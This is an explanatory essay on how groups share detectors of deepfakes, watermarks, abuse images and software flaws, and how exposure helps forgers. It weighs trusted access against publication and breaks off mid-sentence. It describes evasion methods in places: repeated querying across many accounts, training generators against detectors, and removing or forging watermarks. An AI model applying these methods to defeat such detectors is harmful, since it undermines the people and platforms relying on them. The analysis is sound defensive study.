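# Sharing Detection Tools: Open Publication, Coordinated Disclosure and Restricted Access for Trusted Institutions

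## What can a group do with a detector besides publishing it?

A detector is a tool that labels an item (an image, a text, a piece of code, an account) as having or lacking some property. Some detectors identify deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or speech made with AI. Others recognise known images of child sexual abuse, or find flaws in software. Whoever builds a detector has to decide who else may use it. Publishing it makes it available to every defender, but also to the people it is meant to catch.

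In late 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide whether to give outsiders access to its new image detector, "and if so, whom" (OpenAI, 2024). The detector was built to recognise pictures made by DALL·E 3, the realistic image generator the company had just released. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, OpenAI reported that in early internal tests the detector was more than 99% accurate on unmodified images and more than 95% accurate after common edits such as cropping and compression. The company had also considered labelling each file as AI-made. Anyone could have read such a label, but taking a screenshot removes it. The detector still worked on screenshots, but the public could learn nothing from it unless OpenAI let people use it.

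Another worry, besides evasion, was that people would rely too heavily on a detector's results. OpenAI published a detector for AI-written text in January 2023 but took it down that July, because its accuracy was low and people were basing serious decisions on it despite the stated limits. With its image detector, OpenAI chose a middle course between publishing the tool and withholding it. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) announced in May that research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits could apply to test the detector.

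### How detectors work and how they err

NIST, the US standards agency, sorts detectors of synthetic media by what they look for. Some look for a record that the content's maker left on purpose, such as metadata (a note stored with the file) or a watermark (a hidden signal placed in AI-generated content so that a matching detector can recognise it). Forensic detectors, such as OpenAI's 2023 tool, look for traces of AI generation in content that carries no readable mark. In an image, these traces might be shadows that do not fit the light or odd statistical patterns in the pixels.

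Detectors often return a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff at which a score becomes an alarm. The detector can then raise a wrong alarm (a false positive) or miss a case (a false negative). OpenAI reported in its 2024 announcement that its detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of images that no AI had made. It also flagged 5–10% of pictures from other companies' generators. Those alarms are errors for a user who wants to know whether DALL·E 3 made the picture, but correct for one who only wants to know whether some AI made it.

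Moving a detector's cutoff trades missed fakes for false alarms. Layton, Tucker and colleagues, in *SoK*, a systematic review of deepfake datasets, tested a detector of fake speech that caught 95.9% of fakes at its default cutoff but wrongly flagged 36.2% of real recordings. A much stricter cutoff reduced false alarms to about 1%, but the detector then caught only 53% of fakes. Better engineering helps only up to a point. With text, Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?*, if a person and a machine could both have written a passage, no detector can tell from the passage alone which of them did. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest possible average error is half the overlap between the distributions of human and machine text.

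A detector's error rates describe how it behaves on items whose origin is already known. When a user doesn't know an item's origin, the chance that an alarm is right also depends heavily on how common fakes are among the items checked. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is fake and that a detector is right 99% of the time on both fakes and real images. Among 100,000 images, it catches 99 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 real images, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are right.

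In general, if p is the share of fakes among the items, T the share of fakes caught and F the share of real items wrongly flagged, then

share of alarms that are right = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

When p is small, F matters far more than T. With OpenAI's figures of 98% for T and 0.5% for F, about one alarm in six would be right at 1 fake in 1,000. That is better than the 9% above, even though OpenAI's detector misses more fakes. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to a single image detector and to an ensemble of several detectors. With 1% fakes, 57% of the single detector's alarms were right and only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble wrongly flagged real images 9.4 times as often. F varies enormously among current tools. At one fixed cutoff, the image detectors tested in *REALIS* (2026) wrongly flagged 16% of real images on average, but three of them flagged under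 1% and one flagged more than half.

The same detector can be nearly useless to one user and very good for another, depending on how much of what they check is fake. Layton and colleagues considered a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month, about 4 of them deepfakes. The speech detector that ranked best on the usual benchmark measure would catch all 4 but raise 1,182 false alarms, each of which an employee would have to check. They then imagined an image detector that checks only sites already known for fake news, where they assumed that half the pictures were fake. With 90% of fakes caught and 0.1% of real images wrongly flagged, 99.89% of its alarms would be correct. A fact-checker who submits a few suspicious clips is closer to this second case, while a platform that scans every upload is closer to the call centre. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights group that works with video, points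 out that most manipulated media online is messier than the clean recordings on which detectors do best, so both users should expect worse results than the laboratory figures.

### What there is to share

Sharing a detector can mean giving others the tool itself, query access to it, its results, or a list of known items.

Handing over the tool itself gives the recipient the most access. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) puts source code, training data and working software at the permissive end of its scale, with a downloadable app one step below. If the detector is a neural network, the most important part is its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because whoever has them can run and copy the detector. The recipient can use it without limit, and the owner cannot recall the copies or know whether somebody has broken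 into the recipient's computers.

Query access lets users submit items and see the verdicts without seeing the detector itself. The owner keeps the software on its own servers and can open the service to everyone or only to vetted users. The owner can suspend an account that submits a suspicious volume or pattern of items.

A group can also keep its detector private and share only the results. Stray and colleagues call this detection on demand, in which someone without forensic tools sends a doubtful item to an ally who has them. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* describes a working example, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspect material from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts and returns an analysis. The journalist gets an expert's reading of the evidence, which may be more useful than a score alone, without having access to the software.

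Hash matching, unlike forensic detection, finds only items that someone has already identified. It computes a short digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known items. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps such a list for images and videos of child sexual abuse, and its assessors look at every item before adding its hash. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 member organisations subscribed to it that year. A subscriber computes the hash of each upload and blocks any match, without needing to see or store the original image. An exact hash is in practice unique to one file, so chance matches are very unlikely and the base-rate problem that affects forensic detectors mostly goes away.

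A hash list covers only content that someone has already found. Exact hashes also miss altered copies, because changing a single pixel produces a different hash, as IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains. Perceptual hashes, which NIST describes as an alternative, give similar fingerprints to similar content, so they tolerate compression or cropping. Besides sharing its list, the IWF lets companies that build safety tools compute their own kinds of hash from its images inside a secure environment, without taking the images away, according to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*.

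These options differ in exposure, meaning how much an adversary can learn about a detector, from its mere existence up to its full code and weights. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, ranked five levels after consulting people from newsrooms, technology companies and human-rights work. From most exposed to least, they are:

- a trained model that anyone can download;
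- queries open to anyone;
- a published design without the weights;
- a service for approved users;
- private use.

Open queries rank, perhaps surprisingly, as more exposing than a full published design, because someone with unlimited queries can probe the actual detector. Someone who has only the design must find data and computing power to train a copy, and the copy will have somewhat different blind spots from the original. The ranking matters because people circumvent a detector more easily as it becomes more accessible, a problem called the detection dilemma.

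### Who gets it, and when

A group also has to decide who receives any of this and whether the public ever will. People in software security have argued for decades about who should be told of software flaws, and much of the vocabulary comes from that debate. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, a guide from the oldest coordinator of software flaw reports, describes several positions, from telling everyone everything at once to telling nobody. Applied to detectors, these positions give four choices.

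Open publication releases a detector, or its full description, to anyone. A group can instead keep the detector private and run it for its own purposes, and may not even admit that it exists.

In coordinated disclosure, a group first tells the people who can act on the information, in confidence, and then tells the public at an agreed time. The confidential period is called an embargo. The practice comes from software security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker, the two agree on a timetable, and they publish together, ideally once a fix exists. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes this as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage during the repair, and the process ends only when nobody else needs to know anything.

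Restricted sharing gives a detector only to chosen recipients and sets no date for publication. One form is trusted access, a programme under which vetted recipients may use a restricted tool on stated terms. Another is sharing within an information-sharing consortium, a standing group whose members exchange warnings, fingerprints or tools under common rules. The IWF's hash list is a long-standing example of restricted sharing, and no one expects a publication date for it.

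Coordinated disclosure and restricted sharing can look identical at first, when a few outsiders have a detector that the public lacks. Coordinated disclosure ends the exclusion on a set date, so a newsroom left out in March might know that it will have the tool in June. Under restricted sharing, the newsroom has to wait until somebody admits it, which may never happen, so far more depends on the rules of admission and on who applies them. Stray and colleagues found in 2021 that most detection technology was either held privately by large companies, released as open source by researchers, or sold by vendors to almost any customer. As a result, journalists, courts and civil-society groups were less likely to have the most effective tools, and the tools they could get were easier to beat.

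What a group shares and whom it shares with are separate decisions. For example, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public page where anyone can upload an image and check whether it carries OpenAI's watermark or metadata. This lets everyone query the detector without OpenAI publishing it. If the page finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them.

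### Evasion and attack

How much caution a detector needs depends on what an adversary could do with a stolen copy. Stolen deepfake detectors, watermark detectors and hash lists of abuse images mainly help people evade detection. A forger who has the detector can alter a video until it passes, and an offender with a hash list can check which files it covers. The detector then loses some or all of its usefulness, and defenders may go on trusting it after it has stopped working. A leaked detector can also help produce better fakes, because, as Leibowicz and colleagues note, one common way to build a generator of fakes is to train it against a detector until the detector fails. Still, a stolen deepfake detector makes an existing kind of weapon harder to detect and does not give the thief a new one.

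A tool that finds software flaws is dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Unlike a forger, who looks for what a deepfake detector misses, an intruder can use what a flaw-finder catches, because each real flaw is a possible way into a system until the owner repairs it. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, made this problem acute. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that in internal tests the model both found and exploited such flaws without human help.

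Anthropic chose restricted sharing for Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the company as saying it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". The company hoped to offer models of that class widely eventually, but gave no date.

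The difference between evasion and attack also changes which of the four things a group can safely share. Results are usually the least sensitive for deepfakes, because a newspaper can report that a video is fake and reveal little about how experts knew. For software flaws, the result may be the most dangerous thing to share, because a precise report of an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker who has never had access to the tool that found it.

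## Why does a detector work less well once more people can use it?

A detector becomes less useful as forgers learn what gets past it, and every additional user gives them another way to learn. This is the detection dilemma, which Leibowicz and colleagues thought was more serious in some situations than in others. How much a forger gains depends on how exposed the detector is and how skilled the forger is, and some combinations are nearly harmless.

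### Skill and exposure

Leibowicz and colleagues sort adversaries by how well they can avoid detection. The least skilled rely on apps that other people made, like the teenager in one of their examples who fakes recordings of schoolmates to get them into trouble. Someone of middling skill can probe a detector and combine other people's code to beat it. The most skilled can do original research or pay for it, as a military intelligence agency can. Across the five exposure levels, the analysis comes to roughly this:

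| Who can use the detector | What low skill gains | What middling skill gains | What high skill gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, as a downloadable trained model | Nothing, until somebody builds an easy evasion tool | Can hide the traces that the detector looks for | Can train a better generator against it |
| Anyone, through queries | Can retry by hand | Can vary a fake until one version passes | The same, faster and from more accounts |
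| Nobody, but the design is public | Nothing | Very little | Can train a copy and rehearse on it |
| Approved users | Nothing | Nothing | Can steal a user's login |
| The owner alone | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing directly |

The low-skill column is the least stable because people with little skill can get tools that skilled people build. In one scenario, a researcher uses all the published detectors to train a generator that defeats them. A student who only wants to make funny videos then adds the generator to a free editing program, which gives it to a teenager who could never have built it.

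When only approved users have access, the main danger is a stolen login. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a spy who has recorded a reporter's password and uses it to check whether a planned batch of fakes will get past the detector. The detector's owner notices the jump in traffic and locks the account, though the spy may already have some answers by then.

The authors worked these scenarios out with ten outside experts, so they rest on informed judgement and not on measured failure rates.

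### The arithmetic of retrying

For open queries, Leibowicz and colleagues do give a number. A forger who keeps submitting slightly altered versions of one fake will beat a detector that is 99.9% accurate after 1,000 tries on average. If m is the share of versions that the detector misses, and each try is independent of the others, then

chance of at least one miss in n tries = 1 − (1 − m)^n

With m = 0.001, the forger has a 9.5% chance of success within 100 tries, 63% within 1,000 and 99.3% within 5,000. A limit of 100 queries per account therefore does little to stop a forger who opens 50 accounts, which together allow 5,000 queries.

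The example assumes a lower miss rate than some real detectors have. OpenAI's image detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 pictures, so m is about 0.02. The average then falls to 50 tries, and a forger using a single account with 100 queries would succeed 87% of the time. The fake-speech detector that Layton and colleagues tested missed 47% of fakes at its strict cutoff, so a forger would need only about two tries on average. Setting a cutoff to flag fewer real recordings also reduces the number of tries a forger needs.

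The formula's weak point is that it assumes attempts are independent. Suppose a detector misses 1 fake in 1,000 because that fake lacks the traces it detects, and small edits never remove the traces from the other 999. The miss rate is still 0.1%, but a forger who starts with one of the 999 would never get it past the detector by making small edits, however many times they tried.

*WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how far real detectors behave like this. The researchers had a language model turn advice from public websites into 156 simple image-editing tools, then tried them on 105 AI-generated images against six detectors. They assumed an attacker who has no forensic training and sees only a verdict, real or AI-generated. Depending on the detector, the average tool worked on 3% to 23% of the images that the detector had originally caught. The researchers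 then tested every combination of eight of the strongest tools, which gave up to 1,275 versions of each image. At least one version passed for more than 95% of the images with five of the detectors, and for more than 80% with the sixth, SIDA-13B. These are worst-case figures because an image counts as a success if any version passes, and a forger who uploads a single version has much poorer odds.

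SIDA-13B should have been fooled more often than it was if the attempts had been independent. The average tool, with up to five settings per image, fooled it on about 5% of images, or roughly 1% per version. At that rate, at least one of 500 independent versions would fool it for 99% of images, and the eight tools in the pool were more effective than average. So some images probably remain detectable after nearly every edit.

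Dependence can also help the forger. A single tool fooled AIDE, another of the six detectors, on every image that AIDE had caught. A forger who finds such a blind spot can exploit it on later images without searching again.

Forgers can also use each answer from the detector to choose what to try next. Against detectors of AI-written text, *GradEscape* (2025) reports that 2,000 queries were enough to bring an attacker's success close to that of someone who had the detector itself. The figure of 1,000 tries is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since an attacker who adapts would need fewer and a fake that the detector keeps catching would take more.

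### What enforcement gives away

A platform can reveal its detector's results without offering a query page. If it removes or labels a fake within seconds of upload, the uploader learns that the file was detected and can change it and try again. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore treat fast automatic action as equivalent to open queries, even if the platform has never disclosed that the detector exists.

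They rank a defender's possible responses by how much each one reveals:

- Immediate removal, labelling or demotion of a post gives the strongest signal.
- Delayed action on a post, or a public debunking, still identifies the item, but the forger gets the answer later.
- A delayed penalty for an account or group, with no mention of the item that triggered it, gives only a weak signal.
- Counting fakes across the whole platform, without acting on any of them, gives none.

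Explaining which tool flagged an item, or what manipulation it found, reveals even more than the verdict alone. But people may be less willing to believe a verdict without an explanation.

Delaying a response to a fake protects the detector but prolongs the harm to the person in the fake. The teenager in the example only needs his recording to stay up for a few hours, so a platform that waits a day to conceal its detector has given him what he wanted. The platform might do better to act at once when a fake targets a private individual, and to delay only for organised propaganda campaigns, whose operators are more likely to be running tests.

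Malware authors used a service called AVCheck to test their programs against major antivirus products before using them on anyone. *Law enforcement take down AVCheck* (Cimpanu, 2025) reported that the service had existed for over a decade. The Dutch police described it as one of the most widely used services of its kind, according to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE). American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took it offline in May 2025, seizing four domains and a server (CyberScoop, 2025). Antivirus companies sell their detectors to the public, so they had little chance of keeping them from the people who ran AVCheck.

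### Training generators against detectors

Retrying gets one fake past a detector, but training a generator against the detector makes all the generator's later output harder to catch. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for a harmless purpose, to rid AI pictures of people of overly smooth, oily-looking skin. They rewarded an image generator when two detectors rated its pictures as likely to be real, and separately rewarded it for following the user's prompt.

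The researchers used detectors to score how real pictures looked, from 0 to 100. The original generator, FLUX.1-dev, averaged 41 and 21 on the two detectors that later supplied the training rewards. After training, its successor averaged 71 and 38. Scores also rose on detectors not used in training, from 15 to 32 on Effort and from 43 to 93 on GPT-5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had prompted to look for signs of AI generation. Keeping one detector private gives only partial protection if forgers can train against others that look for similar traces.

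Detector feedback may not account for all of this improvement, because the training also included example pictures. FLUX-Krea, whose makers used human-selected images to improve its realism, scored 79 on GPT-5 without any reward from detectors. More realistic generators produce images that are harder to detect, even when nobody trains them to evade detectors.

*Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) measures how much a detector's feedback helps a system that rewrites AI text to evade detection. The system evaded detection 94.6% of the time after training with the feedback and 92.4% of the time after training without it. The feedback mainly improved the writing, making it more fluent by the usual automatic measure and keeping it slightly closer to the original meaning.

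Defenders can use the same method on their own detectors to find weaknesses before a forger does. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes a technique that uses a detector's scores to steer an image generator towards realistic pictures that the detector gets wrong.

### Measured effects of attacker access

How much a detector helps attackers depends heavily on how detailed its answers are. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers who had no detector with attackers who received a yes/no verdict, an overall measure of the strength of the evidence, or a separate score for every token (a word or part of a word). The study tested several text watermarks, with a threshold that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts.

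Some of the attackers tried to remove the watermark from AI-written text. Others tried to forge it, meaning that they added the signal to text written by a person so that the detector would wrongly attribute it to an AI company's model. For one of the watermarks, the attackers succeeded this often:

| Attack | No detector | Yes/no verdict | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
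| Removal by changing 10% of the text | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of the text | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

Across the four watermarks in this comparison, attackers who could see a detector's yes/no verdict succeeded in removing the watermark through rephrasing 4 to 11 percentage points more often. The gain was modest because rephrasing already worked at least 70% of the time without a detector. The verdict also let attackers stop earlier, so they changed the text a little less. Forgery still succeeded only about 1% of the time or less. Access to token scores had a much larger effect, and forgery succeeded 79% of the time against one watermark.

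Milis and colleagues found that the overall strength of the evidence was almost as useful to an attacker as the token scores. A public page that shows a precise confidence figure may therefore reveal far more to an attacker than one that shows only yes or no, although the two seem like similar services to an honest user.

*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) measured how much an attacker had to damage an image to erase its watermark. The study used 200 photographs and gave attackers full knowledge of the detector, 2,000 yes/no queries to it, a substitute detector, or none of these. Attackers with none of these could still erase the watermark, but only by degrading the image heavily. Attackers with full knowledge of two recent neural-network detectors could erase it with changes close to the smallest that an image file can record. Measured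 by squared pixel error, the attackers with nothing did at least 1,000 times as much damage as those with full knowledge.

The third watermark, Broken-Arrows, dates from 2008 and relies on a secret key. Even when Gesny and Giboulot gave the attacker the key, erasing the mark took about 100 times as much squared error as it did for the two newer designs. It also held up much better against 2,000 queries. How much a detector loses through exposure thus depends partly on its design, and newer designs are not always safer. (The comparison left out cropping and rotation, which the newer watermarks usually handle.)

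The pattern is similar for audio. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) compared attackers with three levels of knowledge about a watermark. Those who had the detector did by far the most harm, raising its error by around 80% while keeping the sound quality high.

Forensic detectors do very badly once an attacker has their weights. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025), the strongest existing detector's accuracy fell from 83.90% to 1.75% under a full-access attack, and several others fell to zero. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 versions of deepfake detectors. Two kinds of attack each had an average success rate above 99% against the detector the attacker held, but the same altered images worked poorly against detectors the attacker could not see.

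This drop is the best evidence for keeping weights private, though doing so protects some detectors more than others. *RAID* (2025), which tested seven detectors of AI-generated images, found that an attack on one mostly carried over to others with a similar architecture. Attacks on a detector built on CLIP, a widely used public image model, worked well against other detectors built on CLIP. The owner of a secret detector may therefore expose part of it by building it on a popular public model.

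*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) argues that attackers in practice rarely have full access to a detector and often cannot make the thousands of queries that some attacks need, so the realistic threat is an attack developed on one detector and then used on another. That seems right for a private detector or a tightly limited service. But once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them has full access.

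### Secret detectors and unfamiliar fakes

Keeping a detector secret prevents forgers from adapting to it, but doesn't help it recognize new kinds of fakes. The best-known demonstration is the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with $1 million in prizes that Facebook and its partners ran from December 2019 to March 2020. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. The best model was right on 82.56% of a test set that entrants could check their models against during the contest.

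The organisers then tested the entries on 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen. The winner, which had ranked fourth on the earlier test, was right 65.18% of the time. Since half the clips were fake, random guessing would have scored about 50%. Leibowicz and colleagues report that the model ranked first on the earlier test fell to 905th, with about 57% accuracy.

None of the forgers behind the hidden clips could have studied the entries. The organisers had made some clips harder with filters and other distortions, but the detectors also faced people, settings and methods missing from their training data. Leibowicz and colleagues describe the hidden clips as coming from the platform's real users, but *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that half came from the internet and the organisers made the other half.

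On the internet clips alone, the best models reached an AUC of 0.734. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Entrants could also keep adjusting their models to do well on the contest's public ranking, which may explain some of the fall in accuracy.

Recent contests have had better results, but detectors still do worse on unfamiliar fakes. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) reports that the top teams in the SAFE Challenge on AI-generated video averaged an AUC of 0.94 on the generators in the public part of the test and 0.84 on the hidden ones. On the hardest generators, they scored in the mid to upper 0.70s. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports no major change in ranking between the contest's public and private tests. The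 organisers allowed each team only one submission in the final phase, which left little room for tuning to the public test.

### When wider access costs little

Wider access does little harm when the attack already works without it. Removing text watermarks is the clearest example. Without a detector, the attackers in Milis and colleagues' study removed the watermark 82% of the time by rephrasing the text, so a public yes/no check could not do much more harm. The check did not make forging a watermark practical either. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a forensic detector with private weights, because an attacker who obtains the weights goes from uncertain to almost certain success.

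Access also matters less when the adversaries are unskilled, but this is less reassuring than it was in 2021. Leibowicz and colleagues assumed that someone like the teenager would have to wait for a more skilled person to package an evasion tool. Li and colleagues tested tools written by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and these tools run on an ordinary computer. A person with no forensic knowledge can now ask an AI model to write them. Most of the tools still fail against any particular detector, and an unskilled forger who can't check which ones work will often choose badly. Free queries let the forger check, so they may now help unskilled forgers more than the original analysis suggests.

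Making retries harder also helps. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a forger with 100 queries per account needs 10 accounts on average. If the forger loses an account after each failure, the average rises to about 1,000. Query limits work in the same way, but only if new accounts are hard to get. How much this deters someone depends on what a single success is worth. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a market manipulator who could make hundreds of millions of dollars by fooling trading software for a fraction of a second, which would justify a great many failed attempts. Far fewer failures would probably deter someone who wants to embarrass a classmate. A forger who finds a weakness that works on every image has to search only once.

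Frequent updates should also reduce the harm from exposure, because an evasion that works today may fail against next month's detector. Antivirus companies rely on this, and they kept updating their products throughout the years when criminals could test against them on AVCheck. There is less evidence that this works for deepfake detectors. The results in *RAID* suggest that retraining the same architecture on new data may leave many old attacks working, and that replacing the underlying model would help more. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that an update can fall short even when defenders know exactly what to look for. In their example, a platform adds a detector for a newly published kind of fake, but the detector still misses one in three. None of the experiments above followed forgers and defenders as both adapted over several months, so it remains unclear how often an owner would have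 to update an exposed detector to stay ahead.

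## What is lost when a detector is kept from the public?

Restricting access to a detector protects it from forgers, but also shuts out journalists, researchers and people wrongly accused because of its results. Advocates of openness argue that publishing a detector lets outsiders find errors, serves more defenders, speeds up research, and allows people to contest its results by having someone on their side examine it. Each argument has a serious reply, though some replies are much better than others.

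### The four arguments

When a detector is kept from the public, outsiders can't test it on their own material. Developers test it only on the material they have, but a newsroom abroad may receive recordings from cheap phones, in languages the developers never tried. If the newsroom had the tool, it could run a few hundred recordings of known origin through it and see how often the verdicts were wrong. The winner of the Deepfake Detection Challenge did poorly on unseen clips, which shows how much worse a detector can perform on new material than expected.

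However, an error report helps only if someone can fix the error. Leibowicz and colleagues describe academics and hobbyists who publish ways to beat detectors even when no fix exists, because they think "security through obscurity" is harmful. The authors object that such people ignore the history of fraud prevention, which has often relied on a period of obscurity. The objection is strong for missed fakes, since a published miss shows forgers how to get another fake past the detector. It is weaker for false alarms, such as when a detector flags genuine recordings from cheap phones. A report of that error gives a forger nothing to copy, although someone who wants a genuine video dismissed as fake might use it.

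The second argument is that restricting access excludes people who need the detector. Journalists want to know whether a source's video is authentic, and human-rights groups often worry that someone will dismiss their genuine evidence of abuse as fake. Publication reaches small organisations that the people running vetting programmes have never heard of, including those in regions where such programmes have few members. The counterargument is that a detector weakened by publication may protect these groups badly, and that its owner can admit many more users without publishing anything.

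Researchers also need code and weights to work out why a detector fails and build a better one, but the same materials help people who train generators against detectors. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes one compromise, the release of Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news so that others could study defences. The team published the code, but for several months researchers had to email for the weights of the larger versions. Such a delay stops only people who cannot train a copy themselves. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI had held back, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

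The fourth argument concerns people who don't want to use the detector but can be harmed by its mistakes. A false alarm can lead a university to accuse a student of cheating, or a court to doubt a witness's video. To contest the accusation, the student needs to know what the detector flagged, what cutoff the university used, and how often the detector is wrong about similar work. The student doesn't need the weights, which few students could interpret. But if only the owner can run the detector, the student has to rely on the owner's error rates. To check them, an expert acting for the student would have to run the detector on comparable essays by known authors. This requires access for someone independent of the owner, which is much narrower than publishing the detector to everyone.

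### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who distrust secret detectors often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, provided that the key remains secret. The key is a short piece of information, such as a random number, that the correspondents share. Designs are hard to keep secret because enemies capture machines and staff change sides, and a design takes years to replace, while a key takes minutes. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore permits a secret, but the secret should be small and easy to change.

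A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and knowing the cipher's design doesn't help an attacker guess which one is in use. A learned detector often has no equivalent. Its weights come closest, but they make a poor key because the owner has to retrain the detector to change them, and some evasions that worked on the old version may still work on the new one.

A detector also becomes less secret with use, because every verdict reveals something about how it works. A good cipher's key, by contrast, stays secret however many messages an adversary persuades its owner to encrypt.

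Watermark detectors fit the principle better, because many rely on a secret key that is separate from the published design. But in common designs the same key both adds and detects the mark, so an owner who gives 50 newsrooms a working detector also gives them the key.

Kerckhoffs's principle is thus a weak argument for publishing a learned detector's weights. It is more useful as a warning to the owner to plan for the weights to leak and not to rely on hiding facts that are easy to discover, such as the general method.

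### When disclosure helps security

Computer-security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan held that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, set out to explain when each is right. Swire, a legal scholar, separated two effects of disclosure, the help it gives attackers and the help it gives defenders. Each can be large or small, which gives four cases:

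| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Public-domain facts are those anyone can already find. In the open-source case, publication brings in reviewers and gives attackers little new information. In the military case, outsiders have little to teach the defenders, so secrecy is best. The information-sharing case is harder because defenders need the information, but attackers would also benefit from it.

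Different parts of a single detector can belong in different cells. Its false-alarm rate on each kind of genuine recording looks like the open-source case. If one platform runs the detector for itself, the weights look like the military case, but they move closer to the information-sharing case once hundreds of newsrooms need the tool.

Swire explains the disagreement between the two camps by arguing that secrecy works best against a first attack. An army that discovers a hidden minefield by walking into it suffers heavy losses. Hackers lose almost nothing by repeatedly probing a firewall or a mass-market program, so its secrets do not last. Swire's model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that secrecy helps the defender a great deal in secret surveillance.

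A deepfake detector that answers anyone's queries resembles a firewall, because attackers can test it repeatedly and learn from the results. Keeping its weights secret therefore helps only if the owner also limits queries. A detector that silently counts fakes is closer to secret surveillance, since it gives attackers no answers to learn from.

Swire concludes that disclosure helps defence more when there are many third-party users, no good way to reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command to install a better defence. Newsrooms and fact-checkers are numerous and have no common chain of command, but a detector's owner can reach at least some of them privately. This is the main argument for trusted access over open publication, and it gets weaker as the owner misses more of the friendly users.

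Some owners keep a detector secret mainly to gain an advantage over competitors. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates this motive from security. An owner may have both motives and mention only security. One test is whether the owner would still withhold the detector from someone who posed no security risk but might build a rival product.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what happens after research is published with what would have happened anyway. Publication helps attackers less if they could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another, or if they cannot understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the work but not to produce it. Shevlane and Dafoe give detectors as an example of defensive knowledge that attackers can use against defenders, because the design of a detection system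 may show how to avoid it.

Defenders gain more from publication when it brings new people to the problem, when an effective fix exists, and when that fix can be distributed at low cost. Disclosed software flaws usually meet these conditions well. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Mechanical locks are a poor fit for publication by the same criteria. When a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

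Detectors fall somewhere between the two. Retraining may only partly fix a blind spot. An update to a hosted service reaches every user at once, while downloaded copies keep the weakness until each user replaces them. Open publication can therefore delay repairs, even though it brings in the most people to find faults.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. They reject the common argument that publishing is fine because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and tell researchers to ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. Their framework covers only effects on misuse, and they say the other benefits of openness might outweigh a loss of security. One such benefit is helping a wrongly accused student, which won't be included in any estimate of how many fakes get through.

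### Breadth against strength

An invented example makes the second argument, about serving more defenders, easier to test. Suppose 50 institutions have a restricted detector. Each sees 1,000 fakes a month, and the detector catches 90% of them, so together they catch 45,000. The owner then opens the tool to 500 institutions that each see the same number. They face 500,000 fakes, and catch more than 45,000 as long as the detection rate stays above 9%. In general, if n institutions had the tool before and N have it afterwards,

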